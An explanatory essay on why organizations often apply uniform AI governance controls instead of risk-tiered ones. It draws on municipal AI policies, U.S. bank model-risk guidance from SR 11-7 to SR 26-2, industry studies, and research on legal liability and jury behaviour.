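# Why Organizations Prefer Uniform AI Controls over Risk-Proportionate Ones

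## What is the difference between a uniform control and a risk-proportionate one?

In AI governance, a control is a policy, review, approval, restriction or test that an organization applies to its use of AI. For example, an employer may require a legal or security review before staff adopt a new tool, ban some products, or have a person check the software's output. A uniform control applies in the same way to every AI use in its scope, whatever the risk. A risk-proportionate control is stricter for uses where harm is more likely or would be more severe. Proportionate controls usually rely on risk tiers, which are groups of uses that an organization judges similar in risk and holds to the same requirements.

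Regulators and industry bodies generally recommend proportionate controls, but organizations have often started with uniform ones. The *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) that the City of San José, California, wrote for its staff observed that many organizations had banned generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) while others allowed unrestricted use. Both policies are uniform, though one is strict and the other lax, because neither varies with the risk of the use.

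### One company, three uses

A hypothetical retailer with a few thousand employees uses AI to summarize internal meetings, screen job applicants, and issue refunds through a chat agent that can move money on its own. A bad meeting summary usually wastes a few minutes, because the people who attended can see the mistake. A bad screening model can turn away hundreds of qualified people who never learn why, and if it rejects one sex or ethnic group more often, the company may well be breaking the law. Each refund mistake is small and the company can often recover from it, but customers who find a weakness in the agent will exploit it repeatedly.

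The retailer could write one policy for everything, or it could sort the uses first.

| Use | Uniform policy | Tiered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 30-question form, legal and security review, committee approval, a person checks every output | An approved tool, and a ban on recording confidential meetings |
| Applicant screening | The same | Tests for unequal error rates before launch and every year after, notice to applicants, a person makes every rejection, an executive signs off |
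| Refunds | The same | Automatic up to $100 with spot checks, a person approves anything larger, a fresh review if the agent gains new powers |

The uniform policy is too strict for meeting summaries. It also defeats most of the purpose of the refund agent, since an employee has to approve every five-dollar refund. The policy is too lenient for hiring, because a form that must fit every use will cover the vendor and the data but probably omit what matters most in hiring, which is whether the model rejects applicants from some groups more often than others.

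The entries in the tiered column have real counterparts. The City of Long Beach's *Generative AI Guidance* pre-approves Microsoft Teams for AI meeting transcription. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* report, published by the OECD, says teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about "sensitive uses", which affect life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and go through extra governance steps. Hiring would presumably qualify. The fresh review for the refund agent follows a suggestion in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, that organizations reassess a tool when it gains new integrations or access to more data. Connecting an agent that could only issue store credit to the company's bank account changes its level of risk.

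Even the easy case, meeting summaries, should perhaps count as two uses, because a summary of a disciplinary hearing could end up as evidence in a dismissal.

### What "uniform" can refer to

People use the word "uniform" for several arrangements that have different effects. The retailer's single policy applies the same rule to every use inside one organization, while a law that binds a ten-person startup and a bank alike applies the same rule to every organization. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies across the federal government, with a few exclusions, and sorts systems into four impact levels. The EU's AI Act also covers organizations of every kind but treats some uses more strictly than others. So a law can be both the same for everyone and proportionate, and a company subject to such a law can still put all its own projects through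 one form.

A uniform floor combines the two approaches by applying a small set of controls to every use and adding stricter ones at higher risk tiers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends something close to this for automated decisions. It says that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight and that lower-risk processing may justify lighter approaches, but that the organization should always define its oversight clearly, document it and train people for it.

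San José has a baseline of this kind. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) require everyone to check AI output for errors, use a separate account for city work, and keep non-public information out of any tool the city has not issued. Beyond these rules, the guidelines classify uses as low, mid or high risk, with job evaluations in the high-risk class. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) prohibits some uses outright, such as emotion analysis and real-time covert biometric identification.

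The city later relaxed one part of that floor. In 2023 it had staff report their use of generative AI through a form that took about a minute. They did not have to wait for an answer, and the city used the data only to track overall usage. The form asked what they had used the tool for and how much time they thought it had saved, and required them to upload a copy of the conversation, according to Government Technology. In April 2025 the city clarified that each person need report only once per type of use. Someone who drafts grant applications with AI now reports it only the first time, so the rule still covers everyone but takes much less work.

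Canada's scheme also has a floor, and it is heavier. Every system in scope goes through the same questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score determines the system's impact level. Under the directive as it stood before the June 2025 amendments, a Level I system needed no peer review, special training or senior approval, and could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level IV, a person had to make the final decision, at least two outside experts had to review the system, and the Treasury Board had to approve it. The tiers depend on a uniform control, the questionnaire, because the government cannot know which level applies until someone has answered the questions.

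### How finely to divide

A tiered policy is uniform within each tier. If the retailer puts applicant screening and employee credit checks in its top tier, both get the same tests and need the same executive signature, even though they differ. In practice, an organization chooses how many tiers to have and where to draw the lines between them.

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats this as a general problem of law: "how finely are different sorts of behavior to be distinguished?" Kaplow notes that the reasoning also applies to the internal organization of firms. Finer distinctions lead to better behavior but are harder to write, understand and enforce. If a regulator sets a single penalty for all pollutants based on their average harm, companies will release too much of the worst chemicals, which are underpriced, and spend too much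 avoiding the mild ones. Similarly, a single level of AI review set for the average use gives the riskiest uses too little scrutiny and the mildest too much. Finer distinctions are most useful when harm varies widely between cases and information about each case is easy to get. The potential harm varies widely across the retailer's three uses, but a firm whose only AI tools are a dozen programs for drafting text would lose little by having one rule.

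Risk categories are also hard to define well. San José's 2025 guidelines list public memos as an example of mid-risk use, but then classify them as high-risk because the public will read them. The same revision moved computer coding from prohibited to high-risk. An employee trying to follow the rules exactly could have misclassified either use. Where teams classify themselves, as they do with most intake questionnaires, Kaplow points out that finer categories also lead some people to gather information only to decide how best to report what they are doing, without changing what they do.

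### Rules and standards

Controls differ in when their details are settled, as well as in how finely they divide cases. Legal scholars describe this difference in timing as one between rules and standards. A rule, such as "a person must approve any refund over $100," has its content fixed before anyone acts. A standard, such as "refunds must have appropriate human oversight," leaves much of its content to whoever judges the case later. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the tradeoff. A rule typically takes more work to write, because somebody has to find out whether $100 is the right figure, but it is then easy for employees to apply and for others to check. A standard is quick to write, but each team and each later reviewer has to work out what "appropriate" means.

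Rules therefore suit frequent activities, and standards suit rare ones. In the 1997 entry, Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners. Many of them handle the same fluids, and few could work out the environmental effects alone, so it is better for the state to study the matter once and tell them how to dispose of the waste. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study may never be worth its cost. The retailer issues thousands of refunds a week, so it should have a rule for them. A standard is enough if it wants to try an AI system once to negotiate a warehouse lease.

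Whether a control is uniform or risk-proportionate is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. For example, "All AI use must have appropriate human oversight" is a uniform standard, and Canada's table of requirements by impact level is a tiered set of rules.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver compared three ways to write the American regulation that retires airline pilots at 60. The first bars anyone who has turned 60. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident." The third uses long tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. Diver judged them on transparency (whether the words mean the same thing to everyone), accessibility (whether people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (whether they produce the results the policymaker wants). The age rule is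 perfectly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely and may let some keep flying who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to fit the policy's purpose, but different people interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

AI policies come in the same versions. "Every AI tool needs committee approval" resembles the birthday rule, "use AI responsibly" resembles the unreasonable-risk standard, and a questionnaire of 106 items resembles the tables. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because if the aviation regulator lets especially fit sixty-year-olds keep flying, it has to define "especially fit," and every available definition is vague, inaccurate or laborious. Diver adds that arbitrary rules attract requests for waivers, and processing them can use up many of the resources the simple rule saved.

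Standards also cause problems, because organizations can interpret them differently. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, reports evidence that organizations are inconsistent in how they implement the standard of "meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions.

### Ordinary reasons for having one rule

A company may therefore choose a uniform control for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, auditors or blame. Expertise is scarce, and under a risk-proportionate control somebody has to judge which tier each use belongs in. A firm with one lawyer who understands AI may prefer to spend that lawyer's time on reviews instead of sorting. Decisions also take less work when nobody has to argue about categories. Diver found that agencies with crowded dockets tend toward the most transparent rules. Of four agencies Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the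 largest caseload and the clearest penalty standard. Large, scattered enforcement staffs are another reason to prefer clear rules, because head office cannot watch how each inspector uses discretion. A retailer with managers in two hundred stores has a similar problem.

Consistent treatment has some value in itself. Two departments that propose the same tool should get the same answer, and a transparent rule makes that more likely by leaving less to the decision-maker's judgment. Such a rule is also easier to teach. New employees can remember "never paste customer data into a chatbot" after hearing it once, but not a table of impact levels.

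These reasons are good, especially for controls that take little effort each time, such as an approved-tools list or a one-minute form. They weaken as the effort grows. Sending every AI project to a six-week review avoids sorting projects by risk, but the reviews take far more effort than sorting would have.

### Where the next hour of review should go

The argument for proportionality is that reviewers have limited time, so an organization should spend each additional hour where it prevents the most harm. If an hour on the applicant screener would probably catch a flaw that affects hundreds of people, and an hour on meeting summaries would catch a few misspelled names, reviewers should spend the hour on the screener. As they find its obvious flaws, they find less in each further hour, and at some point their time is better spent on the refund agent. A dangerous use does not automatically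 deserve more review, because the choice depends on what the next hour would achieve. If more review would find nothing, the organization should restrict or drop the use and send the reviewers elsewhere.

AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* warns that without a structured approach, teams may overgovern low-risk systems or miss hidden risks in high-impact ones. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) gives a small example from a system that handles appeals against refusals to authorize medical treatment. Of eleven test cases, the system held six for a person to review before anything happened. The other five were clear-cut and went to a queue from which reviewers check 10%. A uniform control requiring review of all eleven would have kept the safeguard but saved reviewers no time. Eleven cases are too few to establish that a 10% check is enough.

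The guidance is more confident than the broader evidence warrants. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of 480 AI incidents, finds that rates of non-compliance differ between risk categories and concludes from this that AI systems do not need uniform governance intensity. But non-compliance is a count of unmet requirements, which is weak evidence of how much harm another hour of review would prevent. The study also estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act was above 85% in the 24 incidents where organizations had monitored their own systems, and below 10% across all the incidents. It presents this only as an association. If monitoring does cause higher compliance, that would support a floor of monitoring for every system at least as much as it would support tiers.

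Unlike a uniform rule, a proportionate one also requires someone to estimate, before anything has gone wrong, which uses are more likely to cause harm and whether review would catch it. Diver's article suggests leaving that judgment to specialist staff. It distinguishes rules for the regulated public from an agency's internal rules about where its own staff should spend their effort, and warns that simple internal rules may grossly misallocate resources. Enforcement staff can handle complicated instructions because they are fewer and more alike than the public, trained, and closely supervised. By the same reasoning, the retailer could give its store managers a one-page list of rules and its three reviewers a detailed guide to which projects deserve a week and which deserve ten minutes.

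## Do organizations really end up with uniform AI controls?

San José's 2023 remark that many organizations had banned generative AI was an impression, not based on a count. There is better evidence from American banking, where a federal regulator has acknowledged that some banks turned guidance meant to be risk-based into a fixed routine. The guidance covered quantitative models in general, such as those for credit scores and interest-rate forecasts, and banks have had to work out how far it applied to AI.

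### How "some fixed interval" became every year

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate how much capital they should hold. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or people misuse it. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

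The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked for proportionate controls. Each bank was supposed to adapt the guidance to its own risks, business and use of models, and a community bank with a few moderately complex models might do significantly less than a large bank. The rigor of validation, which checks that a model performs as intended, was also supposed to depend on how complex the bank's models were and how much they mattered. A footnote added that small banks that bought their models from vendors might not need in-house developers.

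The trouble probably started with one paragraph on page 10, which contains two different recommendations. Banks should review each model "at least annually" to see whether it is working and whether the existing checks are sufficient, and this review could simply affirm earlier work. The agencies also call it "generally good practice" to put all models through full validation "at some fixed interval," but they don't say how long the interval should be. Full validation is a much bigger job, in which staff who did not build the model examine its design and data, check that it is running correctly, compare it with alternatives, and test its past predictions against what happened. But the only interval the paragraph specifies is a year, and a cautious compliance officer could easily have applied it to both.

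That explanation is an inference from the wording, but the OCC documented the result in its October 6, 2025 bulletin, *Model Risk Management*. The OCC wrote that people had understood the guidance as prescriptive and had sometimes taken the "fixed interval" to mean every year. Even small, less complex banks had run full annual validations, or set up their own modeling teams in case something went wrong with a vendor's model, without regard to whether this was reasonable given their risks. Some banks may therefore have hired specialists who, according to the 2011 footnote, might not have been necessary.

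A small bank might have one model that sets mortgage rates and another that predicts how much cash its ATMs will need. An error in the first could lose money on every loan for years, while an error in the second means an extra trip by an armored van. If the bank fully validates both every year, it has a uniform control, even though the guidance it follows calls for controls proportionate to risk.

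In the bulletin, the OCC told community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) that it does not require annual validation. It promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for the frequency or scope of its validation, as long as the bank's choices were reasonable given its risks. It also promised to repeat this message to its examiners, which suggests that at least some of the pressure had come from them.

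The bulletin is good evidence that the problem existed, because a regulator has little reason to invent a misreading of its own guidance. It is weaker evidence of how widespread the problem was. The OCC wrote "sometimes" and did not say how many banks were involved. It also had a reason to stress the cases of excess, since it was explaining a policy intended to reduce regulatory burden.

Banks had been making a broader version of the complaint. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, wrote to the White House three weeks after the bulletin. It argued that individual sections of the 2011 guidance were often prescriptive despite the general promise of flexibility, and asked regulators to let banks tailor each part of their practice "instead of a one-size-fits-all approach." It wanted examiners to focus on a model's actual risks more than on whether a bank has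 reproduced every detail of a control framework. It also said that extensive documentation and validation before launch can delay even the lowest-risk AI tools.

The association is an interested party because its members compete with lenders that face less supervision, and it offers no figures on how many tools were delayed or for how long. But its members include the country's largest bank holding companies, so if the complaint is accurate, the problem went beyond community banks. The letter also asks regulators to find ways to evaluate banks uniformly, because examiners had interpreted the guidance inconsistently. A bank can reasonably want both tailored controls and consistent examiners, but the easiest way to make examiners consistent is to give them all the same checklist.

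### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, the amount of oversight depends mainly on a model's materiality, which consists of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier.

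A model can be material because of its exposure, like one that prices $20 billion of mortgages, or because of its purpose, like one that produces a figure regulators require for a small portfolio. A model that forecasts calls to the help line has low exposure and a less important purpose, so the bank may only need to keep it on a list, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material. For example, managers might start using the forecast to decide which branches to close. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. An opaque mortgage model would need more work than a simple one used for the same loans.

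Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, lists the annual expectation among the deletions, along with explicit expectations about the role of boards. The timing of validation now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that use many complex models or go beyond traditional community banking.

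The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that regulators can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. A bank should therefore not be criticized just for skipping a yearly validation of its ATM model, but it can't cite the guidance in its defense if it endangers itself with an untested lending model.

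In April 2026, SR 26-2 gave banks a clearer way to sort their older models by risk, but it leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving." It covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, for example, but not a chatbot that answers customers. Banks are still supposed to use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need.

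Some advisers worry that the agencies have loosened too much. In *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026), the accounting firm Forvis Mazars warns that scaling back too far could expose a bank to unnecessary risks and weaken its governance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, agrees that the old framework did not fit large language models. But it argues that removing the framework without a substitute is dangerous, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. If so, banks had good reason to treat it as binding.

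These worries are plausible, because a risk team that could once cite an annual requirement now has to persuade managers that a particular model deserves the expense, and it may lose that argument when budgets are tight. But SR 26-2 is less than a year old, and the warnings are predictions. Scaling back validation also takes work. The consultancy CRA (2026) reports that many banks think they already know which models are material, but that many of them will need significant effort to measure exposure, as the new guidance calls for. A bank that has not done this work may find it simpler to keep validating everything.

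Supervisors soon turned their attention to generative AI. By June they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

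The OCC followed in November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order does. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase, and that banks may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency they hand over and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. By this reasoning, the retailer's refund agent would need more attention than its meeting summaries, even if a far more capable model wrote the summaries.

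Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no requirements for banks, but the firm expects it to show them what examiners may consider. The framework has sixteen components, from privacy to testing. Banks have already turned one flexible OCC document into a yearly obligation, and a cautious bank could turn these components into a form for every AI project.

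### Outside banking

The broadest evidence on other industries comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of the work companies do to make their AI systems fair, safe and accountable. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. Most relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys.

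The review finds that company practice has become more formal. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts often did this work on their own initiative, while more recent studies describe written policies, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. These formal rules are not necessarily uniform. Some of the newer arrangements are at least partly proportionate, since leading firms now check that AI tools meet specific risk thresholds before deployment.

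However, more than 100 of the 161 papers report that the available policies, processes and tools are too general for the work at hand. Healthcare staff wanted help with clinical risk prediction and triage. Finance staff had to deal with fair-lending law and limits on collecting demographic data. Teams building chatbots found that standard fairness software, designed for systems that sort cases into categories, could not assess a conversation. In one study in the review, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their model. Uniform controls can arise this way without anyone choosing them, because a team that cannot tell which tests matter runs them all or fills in the whole checklist.

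These findings support the premise only indirectly. A checklist can be too general for a hospital even if the company reserves it for high-risk systems, and a company with well-tailored tools could still require every project to use them. Practitioners in some studies also feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, but they blamed a lack of time and staff, which could just as easily have the same effect on a tiered process. The evidence is also limited because only nine of the papers included participants from Asia and few researchers observed people at work instead of asking them about it.

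Surveys cover more companies, but their questions are less useful. Deng and colleagues describe two from 2024 in which practitioners broadly agreed that their companies had policies or guidelines on responsible AI. That doesn't show whether the controls are uniform, because a company that bans chatbots and a company with five tiers of controls could both truthfully say they have a policy. For one of the two surveys, Bughin questioned more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, and found that organizations struggled to apply major technology companies' guidelines because these did not correspond to particular stages of development.

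In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) write for Boston Consulting Group that companies' AI risk programs have created friction through "one-size-fits-all processes and duplicative reviews." They describe legal, security, risk and engineering staff reviewing the same submission and often reaching different conclusions, while low-risk requests take attention away from high-risk ones. Some teams give up on good ideas, and others bypass the process.

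Their remedy is to route each request into one of four tiers according to its risk, its novelty and whether the company already has safeguards for it:

| Tier | Example | Handling | Estimated share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Meeting summaries and follow-up emails | Hours, with no wait for approval | At least 75% |
| Trust but verify | Extending an approved chatbot to a new product line | Days | Up to 20% |
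| Strategic review | Drafting credit memos for small-business loans | Full expert review | 5% to 15% |
| Prohibited | An agent on a newly adopted model that moves money without approval | Refused | Not given |

If the estimates are right, a company with a single process fully reviews three requests that barely need it for every one that might. But Mills and colleagues present no data for the shares or for the claim that uniform processes are common, and they say only that self-service could "conceivably" cover 75%. Their firm also sells advice on replacing such processes. The article is useful as a description of a problem they presumably see among clients, but those clients may well have hired the firm because their governance was slow.

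It is even harder to trace what became of the outright bans of 2023. The American Banker piece asserts, without giving a source, that most institutions now have an AI committee, an approved list of tools and a policy against using any others. If this is true, many organizations have replaced a ban on all chatbots with a ban on all but a few. This is a real change, because somebody has judged which products are safe enough to use, but the list sorts tools instead of uses. An employee at the hypothetical retailer could use the same approved assistant to polish a newsletter and to rank job applicants. Unless the company also has a rule about purposes, like San José's high-risk class for job evaluations, it applies the same control to two very different risks.

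### Tiers on paper

Some evidence also goes against the premise that controls end up uniform. MathWorks, a company that sells modeling software, says that any mature model risk team already rates its models by risk and adjusts validation to match, and notes that SR 11-7 itself told banks to do this. KPMG's *From Compliance to Value* describes SR 26-2 as largely formalizing what mature teams had begun to do over the past decade. Yet the same page says that SR 11-7's rigidity often led teams to devote substantial validation capacity to models that posed immaterial risk.

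Both of KPMG's statements could be true. A large bank might rate its models from one to three and test the top group more deeply, but still review every model every year because it believes it must. Much of its effort would then be uniform even though its policy is tiered. Small banks may never have built tiers, because a bank with five models can validate all of them.

Public bodies also tier their AI controls by risk, as Canada's directive and San José's guidelines show. These examples are easy to find because governments publish their rules. Private companies usually don't, and those that do, such as Microsoft, are likely to be unusually proud of their systems. Published examples therefore probably make tiering look more common than it is. Consultants' accounts probably make it look rarer than it is, because they come from companies with problems to solve.

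None of these sources measures how much an organization's treatment of AI uses varies with their risk. To find out, a researcher would have to sample AI uses at each company, have outsiders rate their risk, and record how long reviewers spent on each and what they changed. If the job-applicant screener and the meeting summarizer both waited six weeks and received the same conditions, the company would have a uniform control even if its policy listed four risk tiers. The study would also have to count the uses that nobody submitted for review.

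Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the modest claim that some organizations apply uniform controls where their own guidance recommends proportionate ones. The bank case shows that this can continue for years under a text that explicitly calls for tailoring. It seems more likely where staff are few and a supervisor is watching. It is not known whether most organizations do it.

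## How does legal liability favor uniform controls?

Most companies that use AI have no equivalent of a bank examiner, but the people they harm can sue them. The usual test for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is risk-proportionate, but the threat of lawsuits might still lead a company to think that one strict rule for everything is its safest legal course.

American lawyers often express that test as a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Feigenson's (2003) review of research on juries, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, sets out the formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the resulting loss.

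Suppose the hypothetical retailer adds an assistant to its website that answers questions about cleaning products. Without a safety filter, there is a 2% chance each year that the assistant will tell a customer to mix bleach with ammonia and cause $1.5 million in injuries. The expected loss is $30,000, so the retailer is negligent if it refuses to buy a $10,000 filter that would prevent the accident. If the meeting summarizer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the same injuries without the filter, the expected loss is $1.50, and the retailer can skip the filter without being negligent. A court that applied the formula correctly would accept strict controls on the assistant and light ones on the summarizer.

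### Guessing what a court will require

The formula only helps a company that can predict how a court will apply it. There are few precedents on how much review an AI system needs, so the retailer has to guess. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out how a profit-maximizing company would respond to this kind of uncertainty. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, later took the subject to a law and economics journal. A made-up example shows the reasoning:

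| Review of the assistant | Cost of review | Expected harm to customers | Review plus harm | Chance a court finds negligence | Retailer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 90% | $54,000 |
| Moderate | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
| Heavy | $25,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 | 10% | $28,000 |

Moderate review is best for society because it has the lowest total of review costs and harm. If courts reliably required moderate review and nothing more, the retailer would choose it, spend $10,000 and owe no damages. In the table, however, a court has only an even chance of accepting moderate review, and a negligent company pays for all the harm. Heavy review is then cheaper for the retailer because the extra $15,000 cuts its expected damages from $20,000 to $3,000, even though it prevents only $10,000 of harm.

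Uncertainty can also make a company too careless. If few victims sued, the retailer's chance of having to pay might be 15% with no review and 10% with moderate review. It would then expect to lose $9,000 with no review and $14,000 with moderate review, so it would choose no review.

Calfee and Craswell derive the general condition. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm, F(x) the probability that a court finds the company liable, and x* the level of risk that is best for society. At x*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

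[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the probability of liability rise with x. The first term is positive, because the company may escape liability for the extra harm. The second term reduces the gain, because extra risk makes the company more likely to pay for all the harm. If the second term is larger, the company will be too cautious.

A company therefore has more reason to be overly cautious when the damages at stake are larger and when each extra precaution does more to improve its chances in court. This incentive disappears if a negligent company pays only for the harm its negligence added, because falling slightly short of the standard then costs very little. Calfee and Craswell note that when precautions only change the odds of an accident, courts sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for every accident that results. AI cases could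 easily be like this, since it is hard to know whether another week of testing would have prevented a particular bad answer.

This result is mathematical and doesn't show what companies actually do. The article *Probabilistic Compliance* uses a different model and concludes that companies tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, which implies that vague law often produces too little caution.

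The model also doesn't explain why a company would take the same care with every use of AI, only why it would take too much care overall. Even a very nervous retailer has little to fear from meeting summaries, so the model still predicts light review for them. It predicts a uniform rule only with the added assumption that the company can't tell which uses a court will later consider dangerous.

A related idea fits uniform controls better. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable legal rules as long as the rules are clear. By extension, a company might choose an expensive internal rule over a cheaper judgment about risk because it can easily prove it followed the rule, whereas a court might reject its judgment. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it on companies' internal controls.

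### The written risk analysis as evidence

A tiered policy requires somebody to write down that a use is low-risk. After an accident, a lawyer for the injured person can show that document to a jury.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 adults eligible for jury service to consider a lawsuit against a carmaker. In every version, as Feigenson describes the experiment, the company knew that a defective electrical system in one line of cars led to ten burn deaths a year. The versions differed in whether the company had compared the cost of fixing the design with the value of the lives it would save, and in how much it valued a life. Some versions used $800,000, based on average compensatory awards in court, and others used $4 million, based on government data.

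The mock jurors then chose punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation. The median award was ten times higher when the company had done an analysis than when it had not. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few enormous awards than an ordinary average, was one and a half times as high. Awards were also larger when the company had put a higher value on life, even though a higher value implies more concern for safety. The geometric mean was 20% higher and the median was nearly three times as high. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, suggests that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point and had to name a larger number to "send the company a message."

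The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest. Feigenson points out that the difference between doing an analysis and not doing one was significant only at p < 0.10, not the conventional p < 0.05. ExxonMobil also partly sponsored the research in the book Feigenson reviews, which includes this experiment. Participants may also have been thinking of the Ford Pinto, which became notorious because Ford had weighed the cost of a safer design against burn deaths. MacCoun writes in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi's finding should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy.

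Real cases fit this pattern, but they are a biased sample. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared fire risks with the cost of design changes. In a 2015 article, Viscusi counted ten car cases among more than 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million, and reported that a company's risk analysis triggered most of the ten. Selecting cases by award size leaves out any in which an analysis persuaded the jury that the company had behaved reasonably. Such awards also often shrink later, as when a judge cut the $125 million punitive award in the Pinto case to $3.5 million.

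Companies may still react to the headlines. In 2014 General Motors commissioned an investigation into faulty ignition switches, to which it later attributed 124 deaths. The investigation found that the company had given employees a list of words to avoid in writing, including "defect," "dangerous" and "safety." In 2007 General Motors had assumed that a recall would cost about $100 million, but Viscusi found no sign that anyone had estimated how many lives it would save. He blames the earlier jury awards for this culture, which is a reasonable guess. In any case, the company had too little control over a dangerous defect, which is a different failure from applying the same control to everything.

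The experiment is also only partly relevant to risk tiers for AI, because the carmaker knew that people were dying and weighed their lives against money. Jurors would probably not be angered by a note that meeting summaries need little review because attendees can spot the mistakes, but they might be by one that called the cleaning assistant "low-risk" to avoid buying the $10,000 filter. Settling the matter would require giving mock jurors the same AI accident and varying only whether the company had sent the system through a light tier or a standard form.

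Many disputes never reach a jury, and judges may react differently. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges had more accurate beliefs about risk than mock jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

### Judges who accept the policy as proof

There is better evidence from real courts that judges give employers credit for having visible policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) call the underlying process legal endogeneity in *When organizations rule*. Employers respond to a vague law by adopting procedures that look like compliance, such as grievance systems and anti-harassment policies. As these become common, lawyers and judges start to treat them as signs that an employer obeys the law, whether or not the procedures work.

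Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 types of policy, procedure and office. The researchers counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it was adequate. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman accused her immediate supervisor of harassment, and the company's policy required her to report it to him first. The judge acknowledged the flaw but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company.

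*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won. The odds that the employee won anything were about two-thirds lower for each policy the judge deferred to, after controlling for features of the plaintiff, the court and the claim. A finding that the policy was adequate was only slightly worse for the employee. By 1999, more than 35% of trial court opinions involved deference to at least one policy, up from between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s.

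Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues say they can't rule this out, though they found the same pattern when they looked only at rulings where judges were not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. The direction of causation may not matter much to a company's lawyer, who will recommend having a policy if employers with policies keep winning.

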